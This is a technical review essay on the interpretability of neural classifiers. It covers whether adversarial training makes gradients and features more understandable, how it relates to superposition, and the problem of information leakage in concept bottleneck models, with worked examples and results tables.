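The best candidates for features that people cannot recognise are in DINOv2. The tested features were important for classifying particular photographs. Colin and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder for each model, and 83.7% of DINOv2's features had a match in the new dictionary, the highest share of the six models. When they kept only the tested features with a match, localisability was 69.8, slightly lower than before, so unstable features do not explain the poor score. Still, 69.8 is well above 50, and participants who saw nine photographs for a few moments might do better with ninety, or with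 some training.

It is also unclear whether the features that people failed to name are the fragile ones that Ilyas and colleagues found. Ronge and colleagues mention research on adversarial examples as a reason to think that networks learn non-human concepts, but neither they nor Colin and colleagues tested whether a small change to the input could reverse the unnamed features. A feature spread over a whole photograph might be hard to point to but also very hard to disturb with a small change.

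## Does adversarial training make a classifier understandable or make it discard features?

If the features that people fail to name are also fragile, adversarial training should remove many of them, because it penalises a network for relying on anything a small change to the input can reverse. The remaining features should be easier to understand. Pictures made from adversarially trained networks do look much more like objects than pictures made from standard ones. This may be because the network dropped features that people couldn't read, or because it uses the same features in a more readable form. The pictures may also look better without revealing any more about what the network relies on.

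### Gradients and pictures that look like objects

Tsipras and colleagues computed how strongly each pixel affects a network's loss. The resulting maps look like noise for standard networks, but for adversarially trained networks they follow edges and other parts of the picture that matter to a viewer. Researchers call gradients with this property perceptually aligned. The team only rescaled the values and clipped extreme ones, so the improvement does not come from assumptions about what an explanation should look like.

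Tsipras and colleagues then used the gradient to change images far more than the networks had learned to resist. They allowed a total change of 4.7 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.314 in training, and 40 on Restricted ImageNet, compared with 1. With a robust network, the altered image often looked like a member of another class, whereas with a standard network it looked like a noisy copy of the original. They judged these pictures by eye and described their work on gradients as exploratory.

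Engstrom and colleagues provided evidence that depends less on appearance. They altered one photograph until a network's features for it matched those for a second, target photograph, using the same kind of search that produced the robustified set and its control. With a standard ResNet-50, the altered photograph still looked like the original, as in the control set, but with a robust ResNet-50 it came to resemble the target, even when the target's class was missing from the training set.

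When the search was repeated with a limit on how far the photograph could change, the standard network's features came close to the target within a small limit. The robust network's features came close only when the limit was much larger than the changes it had been trained to resist. This is a measurement of the network, so the improvement was not only in the pictures. It does not show whether the robust network has lost useful features or only its sensitivity to meaningless changes.

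Single features also became easier to picture. When Engstrom and colleagues adjusted an image to activate one feature of a robust network, the same concept appeared whatever image they started from, and it matched the concept in the test photographs that activated the feature most. But this agreement covers only the feature's strongest responses, so the limit that Geirhos and colleagues proved still applies, and the pictures show little about its weaker responses.

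### Keeping the pixels that a map ranks highest

A gradient map is a good guide to a classifier only if the pixels with the largest gradients matter most. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this for standard and robust networks in four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels in each image and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent, setting the rest to zero.
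3. Train a new network of the same design on each dataset.
4. Subtract the accuracy of the network trained on bottom-ranked pixels from that of the network trained on top-ranked ones.

They call the result DiffROAR:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{accuracy}(\text{top }k)-\text{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k).$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. If a new network reached 60% accuracy with the top tenth of pixels and 70% with the bottom tenth, the score would be −10 points, meaning the map had ranked the pixels backwards.

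Shah and colleagues ran the test on four image collections with values of $k$ from 5 to 100, averaging the results over five runs. Robust networks passed consistently. A small standard network trained on SVHN, a collection of house-number images, also passed, but the gradients of other standard networks could fail badly. This is evidence that robust networks' maps are more faithful as well as better looking.

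The retraining step weakens that evidence. Retraining is necessary because a network trained on whole photographs may do badly on mostly blank ones just because they are unfamiliar. However, a new network shows which pixels predict the label, but the original network may have used different ones. The choice of surviving pixels can also reveal the label, as with Carter and colleagues' fragments. This could favour maps with object-shaped highlights, although keeping the bottom-ranked pixels may also leave an object-shaped hole.

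To avoid these problems, Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew where the useful pixels were. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a square with two diagonals, which carries no information about the class. The digit is at the top in some images and at the bottom in others. The gradients of robust networks highlighted only the digit, while those of standard networks highlighted both blocks.

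Shah and colleagues call the standard networks' error "feature leakage" because the gradient marks not only where useful features appear in the current image, but also where they appear in other images. They also proved that feature leakage occurs in very wide networks with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the task.

For example, let $a$ and $b$ be the evidence in the top and bottom blocks. The block with the digit has the value +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other has the value 0. A network that computes $a+b$ has a slope of 1 in both blocks for every image. A second network that ignores evidence weaker than 0.2 in either block gives the same answer for every image, but its slope in the block without a digit is zero. The second network has a more readable gradient, though both networks use the same predictive features.

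### Changes that no camera would produce

Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more general explanation that also doesn't require a network to lose useful features. Realistic photographs make up a tiny part of the space of all possible images. Researchers call this part the data manifold. A change along the manifold turns one realistic picture into another, for example by lengthening a cat's ears. A change off the manifold might add speckle that no camera would produce.

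The gradient can be split into a part along the manifold and a part off it:

$$\nabla f=g_{\text{on}}+g_{\text{off}}.$$

A small change of size $\varepsilon$ changes the score by at most about $\varepsilon\lVert g_{\text{on}}\rVert$ if it is along the manifold and $\varepsilon\lVert g_{\text{off}}\rVert$ if it is off the manifold. If a network is much more robust to changes off the manifold than along it, $g_{\text{off}}$ is relatively small, so the gradient points mostly toward other realistic pictures. This would explain why people recognise something in the gradient.

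Suppose two pixels, $p$ and $q$, are equally bright in every real photograph. One classifier uses $p$ and another uses $(p+q)/2$, so they agree on all real photographs. The first has gradient (1, 0) and the second has gradient (0.5, 0.5), which points along the manifold. An attacker limited to a change of Euclidean length 0.1 can shift the first score by 0.1 but the second by only 0.071. Adversarial training would therefore favour the second classifier, without losing accuracy on real photographs. The first classifier's feature is one of the mixtures that Goh described. It equals the useful average $(p+q)/2$ plus $(p-q)/2$, which is always zero in real photographs.

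Srinivas and Bordt proved that off-manifold robustness brings gradients close to the manifold, and that classifiers with the fewest possible errors have this kind of robustness. They also found it in networks trained with adversarial examples, a penalty on large gradients, or smoothing over random noise. This robustness correlated well with perceptual alignment. They measured alignment by comparing a classifier's gradients with those of generative models, which learn what realistic images look like, so the correlation does not directly show what people would recognise.

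This account cannot cover all the features that adversarial training removes, because some fragile features predicted the labels of real photographs in the relabelling experiments. A classifier that stops using those features will usually lose accuracy. Srinivas and Bordt distinguish weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, which have different effects on alignment and accuracy. Plausibly, moderate adversarial training mostly removes responses to unrealistic changes, and stronger training also suppresses responses to realistic changes that predict the label.

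*Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (Wang, Fredrikson and Datta, 2021) focuses on the boundary between classes. "Normal" in the title means perpendicular. Near a smooth boundary, the gradient at an image is roughly perpendicular to the boundary, so it shows which change to the image would alter the classifier's answer. If the boundary is crumpled, the gradient may follow one small fold and indicate little about the rest of the boundary. Robust networks have smoother boundaries, so their gradients describe the nearby boundary more accurately.

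Wang and colleagues then combined the perpendicular directions from several nearby parts of the boundary into a single map. Even for standard networks, these maps were sharper and more concentrated on the object. Since the networks themselves had not changed, some of the difference between standard and robust networks' maps comes from how hard the boundary is to read. But as with SmoothGrad, a map that is sharper and more concentrated on the object is more plausible, not necessarily more faithful.

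### Fewer highlighted pixels

Robust networks' maps also tend to be sparse, with a few strongly marked pixels and many that are close to zero. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace this to the kind of attack used in training. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the most the score can move is about

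$$\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|,$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$. If the attacker instead has a limit on the total change, the most it can move is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}$. Adversarial training reduces the sum that matches its attack.

The two sums favour different classifiers. Suppose a typical image of a class has the value 1 in one pixel and 0.5 in another, and the classifier has to give it a score of 1. It could use both pixels, with weights of 0.8 and 0.4, or only the first, with a weight of 1. The per-pixel attack can move the score by $1.2\varepsilon$ if the classifier uses both pixels, but only by $\varepsilon$ if it uses the first alone. The attack with a total limit can move the score by $0.89\varepsilon$ if the classifier uses both pixels and by $\varepsilon$ if it uses the first alone. Training against the per-pixel attack therefore favours dropping the weaker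 pixel, and the sparse map is accurate because the classifier no longer uses that pixel.

Lunk and colleagues proved a result for networks with one hidden layer, using a close relative of ordinary adversarial training. As the data and the network grow and the attack budget shrinks toward zero at suitable rates, training approaches a classifier with the fewest possible errors. If several classifiers tie, it favours one that keeps

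$$\int \lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert_1\,\mu(x)\,dx+\alpha[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

low. The first term is the average sum of absolute gradients over the data distribution $\mu$, and the second penalises the function's complexity. In this limit, sparse gradients cost no accuracy.

Lunk and colleagues' experiments with ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNet fit the theory. Networks trained against small attacks were about as accurate as standard ones, but their gradients were smaller and sparser. The main measure of sparsity counts gradient values below a threshold, so it would rise even if every value shrank by the same factor. They also used Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the relative sizes of the values, and found the same trend.

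Training against attacks with a limit on their total change to the image did not increase Hoyer sparsity, yet Engstrom and colleagues used this kind of training for the networks that produced their recognisable pictures. Sparsity and resemblance to objects must therefore have at least partly different causes, so a theory of why few pixels stand out is not enough to explain why those pixels form part of an object, such as an ear.

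### Features that share dimensions

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look inside the network for the source of fragility. In superposition, a network has more features than dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $\vec f_i$ is its direction, with length 1, reading feature $j$ from the network's activations gives

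$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,\langle\vec f_i,\vec f_j\rangle.$$

The sum is interference from other features, and $\langle\vec f_i,\vec f_j\rangle$ measures how much two directions overlap.

Suppose 50 features each overlap with a "dog" feature by 0.05. An ordinary image activates two of them at a strength of 1, which adds 0.1 to the reading for "dog". The network can learn to ignore readings below 0.15, so this does no harm. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 0.5, although each contributes only 0.01. The perturbation would look like noise because the features have nothing in common except their overlap with "dog".

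On this account, a perturbation can consist of slight changes to many ordinary features. Gorton and Lewis think this also explains how classifiers learn from relabelled images, since the perturbations would contain mixtures of useful features. Adversarial training could then make the same features easier to read by reducing their overlap, but a network with a fixed number of dimensions may have to represent fewer features as a result. Gorton and Lewis accept that robustness will reduce how much a network can represent if superposition is a primary cause of adversarial examples.

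They tested the idea in a toy network that has to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad \hat x=\text{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

The matrix $W$ contains the features' directions, $h$ is the compressed version of the input $x$, and $\hat x$ is the reconstruction. When each feature is active less often, the network packs more of them into the same 20 units. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks, with features active between 10% and 100% of the time. More superposition generally made the networks more vulnerable, but vulnerability dipped where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

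Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the pair of networks examined closely, the standard one had about twice as much interference as the robust one. Robust networks were also often less vulnerable to attack than their amount of superposition would predict, so how the overlapping features are arranged seems to matter too.

Gorton and Lewis could not measure superposition directly in real networks, so they used sparse autoencoders. They took ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes and allowed each autoencoder 8, 16 or 32 active directions per input. At each setting, the autoencoders reproduced the more robust networks' activations with less error. In the last ResNet stage, a multi-step attack raised the average number of active dictionary features from 126 to 351, as the interference account predicts, but a single-step attack raised it only to 128.

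Reconstruction error can fall because a network activates fewer features per input, even if its superposition stays the same. Gorton and Lewis could think of no cause other than reduced superposition. Suppose two networks each have 20 dimensions and no overlapping features, but a typical input activates five features in one and all 20 in the other. An autoencoder that uses eight directions per input could reproduce the first network's activations perfectly but not the second's. The lower error in robust ResNet-18s may therefore mean that they represent less about each image, not that their features overlap less.

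### Seventy features that were easy to give up

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, a study from August 2026, used the same toy network to test whether adversarial training reduces superposition by dropping features. It labelled 30 of the 100 features robust and 70 non-robust in advance. After adversarial training, the network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of feature activity tested. Standard training dropped none at the two levels where features were least often active.

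The robust and non-robust features differed only in size. The study multiplied the robust ones by 6.0 and the non-robust ones by 0.2, making the robust ones 30 times larger. The network's error is the squared difference between input and reconstruction, so losing a robust feature adds 900 times as much error as losing a non-robust one. The 70 non-robust features contribute about 0.26% of the total squared size of the inputs, so dropping them adds almost no error.

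The attack is also large compared with the non-robust features. When features are active 10% of the time, a typical input contains about three robust features with values near 5.7. The attack is a tenth of the average input size, or about 0.9, while an active non-robust feature has a value of only about 0.19. An attacker can therefore override any non-robust feature.

The task was to reconstruct the inputs, so the features had no labels to predict, whereas Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features do predict labels. The new study shows that adversarial training can discard features that contribute little and are easy to disrupt, but it does not test what happens when easily disrupted features are valuable. Its author acknowledges that the setup only approximates the original definitions and that the result can depend on the difference in size.

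### Smaller circuits, but only for nearly complete explanations

Easier reconstruction does not guarantee that researchers can trace how a network reaches an answer. Elimadi, who also wrote the toy study, tested this in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), using GPT-2 Small, an early language model, rather than an image classifier. Elimadi continued training two copies of the trained model on the same text, one normally and the other with attacks on the numerical codes for its input words.

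The main task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The two copies did almost equally well, at 99.6% and 99.4%. Elimadi then looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections inside a model that are enough to produce its behaviour. To test a circuit, Elimadi kept the normal signals on its $k$ connections and replaced all the others with signals from a sentence in which the names were swapped. The faithfulness of the circuit is

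$$F(k)=\frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k)-Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{normal})-Y(\text{swapped})},$$

where $Y$ is the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. A value of 1 means that the circuit fully reproduces the normal preference.

The model has 32,491 connections. The table shows how many each copy needed to reach a given faithfulness, based on a fixed series of circuit sizes.

| Faithfulness | Standard copy | Robust copy |
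|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard copy needed about half of its connections to reach 95%, and the robust copy needed about 6%. Elimadi found the same advantage at 90% and 95% in other robust copies and with a second collection of text. The robust copy had no advantage for a rough account, and at 70% it needed more connections than the standard copy, though Elimadi considers anything below 85% too incomplete to count as a circuit.

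The internal features also became simpler. A sparse autoencoder reproduced the robust copy's activations with 2.65% less error, and 1,196 dictionary features were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612 in the standard copy. If Elimadi had used only these two measures, the robust copy would have looked simpler at every level of detail, despite the tie at 85%.

The standard copy may need so many connections because the last part of its behaviour comes from many small contributions. That would fit the idea that adversarial training removes weak but useful signals, although the study did not identify what the extra connections do. It also did not test whether people found the smaller circuits easier to understand.

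The robust copy also became worse at another task, in which the model must give a year later than the one in the sentence. Its score fell from 0.671 to 0.442, where 0 means no preference for later years. Matching two models on one task therefore does not guarantee that they have the same abilities.

### What the lost accuracy pays for

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on natural images. In Ilyas and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 4.5 points, which nearly doubled the error rate. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 comparison on ImageNet, the robust network was almost six points less accurate, so it made about a quarter more errors. The size of the drop depends on the strength of the attacks used in training, and Lunk and colleagues found that it was slight for small attacks.

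More data may not remove the loss of accuracy that adversarial training can cause. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy on unmodified images when they had few training examples, most clearly for handwritten digits, but the benefit shrank and then became a loss as they added examples. In their artificial task, the trade-off remains even with unlimited data, because the most accurate classifier relies on an average of many weakly predictive features, which small adversarial changes can reverse.

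This does not conflict with Srinivas and Bordt's proof that classifiers with the fewest errors are robust off the manifold. Each weak input in the artificial task varies randomly, so any small shift produces another realistic example, and there are no off-manifold changes for the classifier to ignore. The attacker changes inputs that predict the label, so the classifier can become robust only by no longer using them.

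Ilyas and colleagues argue that an explanation can be both faithful and meaningful only if training discourages features people cannot understand. If they are right, getting such an explanation requires accepting the lower accuracy, and the standard classifier's higher score includes correct answers that nobody can explain.

The opposing view is that the explanation describes a different and weaker classifier. Suppose a hospital uses a standard classifier to sort tissue samples and wants to know why it flagged one of them. A clear map from an adversarially trained classifier wouldn't explain that decision, even if both classifiers flagged the same sample. The hospital could switch to the adversarially trained one so that the explanations describe the system it uses, but on the tissue images that Mouton and colleagues tested, this would have lowered accuracy by about 12 points. The switch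 would still benefit patients if doctors could use the explanations to catch more errors than it adds, but none of these studies tested that.

The case for accepting lower accuracy also assumes that adversarial training removes the features people can't recognise. But it penalises the use of fragile features, whether or not people can recognise them. A vet might identify a dog's breed from the fine texture of its coat, and a small change to the pixels could erase that texture. Adversarial training would discourage the classifier from using it, even though people would understand an explanation that mentioned the coat. Some of the accuracy may therefore be lost by discarding features that people could have understood, while the classifier still uses unrecognisable patterns like those in Feather and colleagues' synthetic images.

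## What happens when a classifier is built to use human concepts?

A more direct approach than adversarial training is to name the concepts a classifier should use and make every prediction pass through them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an old design of this kind for modern neural networks. The first part of the model, $g$, turns an image $x$ into scores for named concepts, such as "black wings". The second part, $f$, receives only those scores and predicts the label from them:

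$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c).$$

Training requires images that people have annotated with both the label and the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them:

- In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts from images, and $f$ learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces.
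- In joint training, both parts learn at once, by minimising the penalty for wrong labels plus $\lambda$ times the penalty for wrong concepts. A small $\lambda$ lets the model sacrifice some accuracy on the concepts for accuracy on the label.

People can also correct such a model. If the model scores a flaw in the x-ray as a bone spur, a radiologist who notices the mistake can change that score, and $f$ will compute a new answer.

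Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee x-rays, with ten clinical concepts and a grade for the severity of arthritis, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes. On the x-rays, the bottleneck cost no accuracy. On the birds it cost some:

| Bird model | Wrong species | Wrong concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
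| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network, no concepts | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The last concept figure comes from simple classifiers that predicted the concepts from the standard network's internal activity. Joint training closed most of the gap in species accuracy. Koh and colleagues note that it also lets the model adjust its version of the concepts to improve its predictions. An adjusted concept may no longer match its name.

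### Two birds with wings

Suppose a model has to separate two equally common bird species using only the concept "has wings". Both species have wings, so the concept's true value is always 1, and a model given only that value would be right half the time. But suppose the model's score for the concept is 0.90 for every bird of the first species and 0.80 for every bird of the second. The part of the model that predicts the species from this score can then choose the first species whenever the score is above 0.85, and it will always be right. The concept also looks perfectly accurate, because both scores round to 1. Someone who reads the explanation learns that the bird has wings, which doesn't explain how the model identified the species.

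Information theory measures the difference. The mutual information between a concept $C$ and the label $Y$ is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains once the concept is known. Two equally likely species make one bit of uncertainty. The true concept removes none of it and the score $\hat C$ removes all of it:

$$I(C;Y)=1-1=0,\qquad I(\hat C;Y)=1-0=1.$$

The surplus of one bit is concept leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes this leakage about the label from leakage between concepts, which would occur if the score for wings also revealed the colour of the beak.

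Leakage can cause a correct human input to make the model's answer wrong. If a person confirms that a bird of the second species has wings, the wing score rises from 0.80 to 1, and the model wrongly changes its answer to the first species.

### High accuracy from useless concepts

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found the same effect in an artificial example with handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of MNIST images and trained a model with two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", so the true value of both was always "no". The model had to tell odd digits from even ones. Because the classes were balanced, the concepts should have allowed no more than 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

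They had used sequential training, so the first part had learned its concepts without seeing the odd-or-even labels, and training for the label cannot explain the leak. The score for "four" depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four", and that distance differs between kinds of digit. A 9 might get a slightly higher score than a 0, for example. The second part can learn from such differences even when every score means "no".

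Joint training leaks more when an important concept is missing. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues drew three independent numbers for each example and set the label to 1 if at least two were positive. The model's concepts covered only the first two numbers, which determine the label only when they have the same sign, so a model that uses just the two true concepts can be right 75% of the time. The jointly trained bottleneck was right more than 90% of the time. Each of its two concept scores predicted the sign of the missing number at about 0.75, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

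Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unlabelled slot to the bottleneck, hoping it would absorb the missing concept and keep that information out of the named ones. This did not work reliably. A design that removes correlations between the concepts also failed to stop the leak, because uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage on the knee x-rays by training models with only one of the ten clinical concepts at a time. They compared each model with a predictor given the true value of the same concept. The table shows the typical error in the severity grade (root mean square error), so lower is better.

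| Source of the prediction | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential training | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent training | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A jointly trained model did almost as well with one concept as with ten. With only the tenth concept, predicting the grade from the concept's true value gave an error of 0.80, while the joint model's error was 0.44. The joint model's value for that concept must therefore have carried a good deal of other information about the grade. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that independent training may be the only version that works as intended.

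However, independent training does not control how the first part recognises a concept. When Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps for "wing pattern" in the bird models, the highlights covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" did not pick out the leg. This happened with both joint and independent training. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that the bird's eye was highlighted for several different concepts. Saliency maps are fallible, but the paper also shows that the model correctly predicted the presence of some concepts that were not visible in the photograph.

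The annotations may explain this. To remove errors, Koh and colleagues had used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes. A network can therefore recognise the species from any part of the picture and predict the colour of a wing that is not visible. More generally, the first part of the classifier is an ordinary network, and nothing in its training stops it from detecting a human concept using features that people do not recognise.

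### Yes-or-no answers

The obvious fix is to round each score before passing it to the second part. In the example with two birds, 0.90 and 0.80 both become 1, and accuracy falls to 50%, the most that the true concept allows. Havasi and colleagues proposed such "hard" bottlenecks in 2022, along with a version that accounts for dependencies between concepts.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding concept scores on artificial data in which the concepts carried no information about the label. Models that passed on unrounded scores still classified the data with high accuracy. With rounded scores, accuracy fell to about 50%, as expected when the concepts are uninformative.

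Rounding discards useful information when a score of 0.55 reflects real doubt, because the second part receives only a "yes". The same paper runs the concept network many times with random parts switched off, rounds each result and averages them. This recovered some accuracy on tasks where uncertainty about the concepts mattered. Averaging unrounded scores gave even higher accuracy, which the paper attributes to leakage.

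Whether yes-or-no answers stop leakage completely depends partly on how leakage is defined. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* says that hard models cannot leak, because they learn the concepts separately from the label and pass on only binary values. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident. They created meaningless concepts by drawing random planes through the space of possible images and marking every image on one side of a plane as "true". They then trained models to tell odd from even among the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, using only these concepts.

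| Random concepts | Accuracy with yes-or-no values | Accuracy with graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that used the pixels directly reached 99%. With 100 concepts, yes-or-no values gave accuracy 14 points lower than graded scores, but still 28 points above guessing. By the information-theoretic definition, those 28 points are not leakage, because the true answers to a hundred meaningless questions do narrow down what an image shows. A hard bottleneck ensures that the prediction depends on the listed answers, but people still have to check that the questions are meaningful.

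Binary answers can also leak information through mistakes. If a detector answered "no wings" for every bird of the second species, its answers would carry the full bit of information about the species. Anyone who checked the detector's accuracy would notice that half its answers were wrong. But in a model with 112 concepts and an average error of 3.4%, about four answers per photograph are wrong, and a pattern in those errors could reveal something about the species.

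### A number that holds too much

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the training objective, which requires each number in the bottleneck to predict its concept but allows it to contain other information too. In statistical terms, the number must be sufficient for the concept but need not be minimal. Suppose a score's first decimal is 9 when the concept is present. Scores of 0.9037 and 0.9052 then both mean "yes", while the last three digits could identify any of a thousand species. In principle, a single number could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

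Their remedy adds the missing requirement. Let $Z_j$ be the number for concept $j$. Training should reduce

$$I(Z_j;X\mid C_j),$$

the information about the image that $Z_j$ still carries once the true concept $C_j$ is known. Almudévar and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, this amounts to penalising the squared distance between the number and a fixed target that depends only on the concept. For yes-or-no concepts the target is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each number.

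On the log-odds scale, which such networks usually use to compute scores, the two birds' scores of 0.90 and 0.80 become 2.20 and 1.39. The noise alone would reduce the accuracy of the best rule from 100% to about 66%, because these values are less than one standard deviation apart. The penalty then pulls both values toward 3, and if they both reach it, the score no longer contains any information about the species.

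The targets also make it easier for a person to correct the model's concept predictions. An ordinary bottleneck scores concepts in log-odds, where certainty is infinite, so a person who wants to mark a concept "present" has to enter a large finite number instead, usually the 95th percentile of the values seen in training. With the new objective, "present" has a definite value, and replacing the old number discards only the model's prediction for that concept.

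However, a missing concept lowers accuracy more when the bottleneck is stricter. If every number in Mahinpei and colleagues' three-number task carried information only about its own concept, accuracy could not exceed 75%.

### The case for letting information through

That cost is the starting point of Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles if nobody listed scales among its concepts. A strict bottleneck loses no accuracy only if the concepts contain everything the image reveals about the label, or

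$$I(Y;X\mid C)\approx 0.$$

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that this is rare in practice, because annotation is expensive and nobody knows in advance which concepts a task will need. One experiment varied the number of concepts in the bird models. Missing concepts hurt independent training, which limits leakage, more than they hurt the other kinds of training.

Espinosa Zarlenga also disputes that leakage makes models uninterpretable, arguing that this claim is hard to test because critics rarely define interpretability. Espinosa Zarlenga adds that even without leakage, a model's concepts cannot fully explain its predictions if relevant concepts are missing. This second point seems to me to confuse the correct label with the model's prediction, and it fails for a hard bottleneck. Such a model may misclassify a reptile because it has no concept of scales, but the concepts it does have fully explain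 its wrong answer. A leaky model may classify the reptile correctly for a reason that its concepts do not show. Users could reasonably prefer the leaky model if they mainly need correct answers, but not if they need to know the reason for them.

The defence is more persuasive about corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it improves accuracy without making human corrections harmful, and proposes encouraging benign leakage by training the model to predict well when all its concepts are set to their true values. In the two-bird example, the wings score would then be 1 for every bird, so the model would have to store the difference between species elsewhere, which could be in a separate, unlabelled channel.

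In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, qualified the proposal in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. The earlier work had named two conditions for benign leakage. The extra channel should hold all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts, and the information about each named concept should stay in that concept's own slot. Verghese and colleagues proved that corrections can do unlimited damage even when the second condition holds exactly and the first almost holds.

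A simpler case shows how a correction can backfire. Suppose the label is whether a skin lesion has streaks. The streak detector is wrong for 10% of images, and the extra channel marks exactly those images. The second part can learn to reverse the detector's answer whenever it finds the mark, which makes the model right every time. If a doctor corrects the detector's mistakes but the marks remain, the second part reverses the doctor's corrections, and accuracy drops to 90%.

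People will also usually correct a few concepts rather than hundreds. Verghese and colleagues found that training with every concept corrected reduced harm when all concepts were corrected, but did not reliably prevent harm when only some were. They therefore added a penalty that applies whenever correcting one more concept raises the model's loss. Training with both objectives made harmful partial corrections much rarer and milder, and the models kept their accuracy. Safer corrections are useful in practice, but they do not reveal what the extra channel contains.

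One compromise is to put the extra information in a declared side channel and limit its use. Users then know that the concepts are only part of the explanation. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that does this and also lets people specify which concepts may affect which labels. In its clothing example, the label "T-shirt" depends on the concept "tops" and not on every concept in the model. The side channel makes up for missing concepts, and a penalty during training reduces the model's reliance on it. The researchers report accuracy similar to that of unrestricted networks when concepts are missing, and they propose a measure of how much predictions depend on the channel.

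### A leakage score near zero

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the true concepts and the rule for the label are known. The model classifies small drawings of robots into two fictional types, using parts such as the head, antennae and feet. The robots have ten kinds of foot, but only six appear in the training images. The "discovered" set of concepts, which imitates what annotators would list from those images, has a separate concept for each of the six, so none of its foot concepts applies to a robot with one of the other four.

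The team compared the standard concept bottleneck with three variants. CEM represents each concept as a list of numbers, ProbCBM represents each as a probability distribution, and ECBM learns to detect concepts and predict the label from one shared encoding of the image. The team measured leakage about the label and between concepts on one training run of each model.

They also rounded the model's own concept answers to yes or no and entered them as if they were corrections. This changes no answers, so a model that relies only on the answers should keep its accuracy. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots selected for correction. The "machine-labelled" set has the same concepts as the discovered set, but an image-and-text model supplied the annotations.

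| Model | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts | Own answers, discovered | Own answers, machine-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 | −11.3 |
| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 | −3.6 |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 | −13.8 |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 | −44.5 |

ECBM has almost perfect leakage scores. Until someone enters a concept, it predicts the label from the image without using its concept predictions, so those predictions can stay free of extra information. Once someone enters a concept, ECBM predicts from the concepts instead, which is why its accuracy collapsed on the machine-labelled set even though the answers had not changed.

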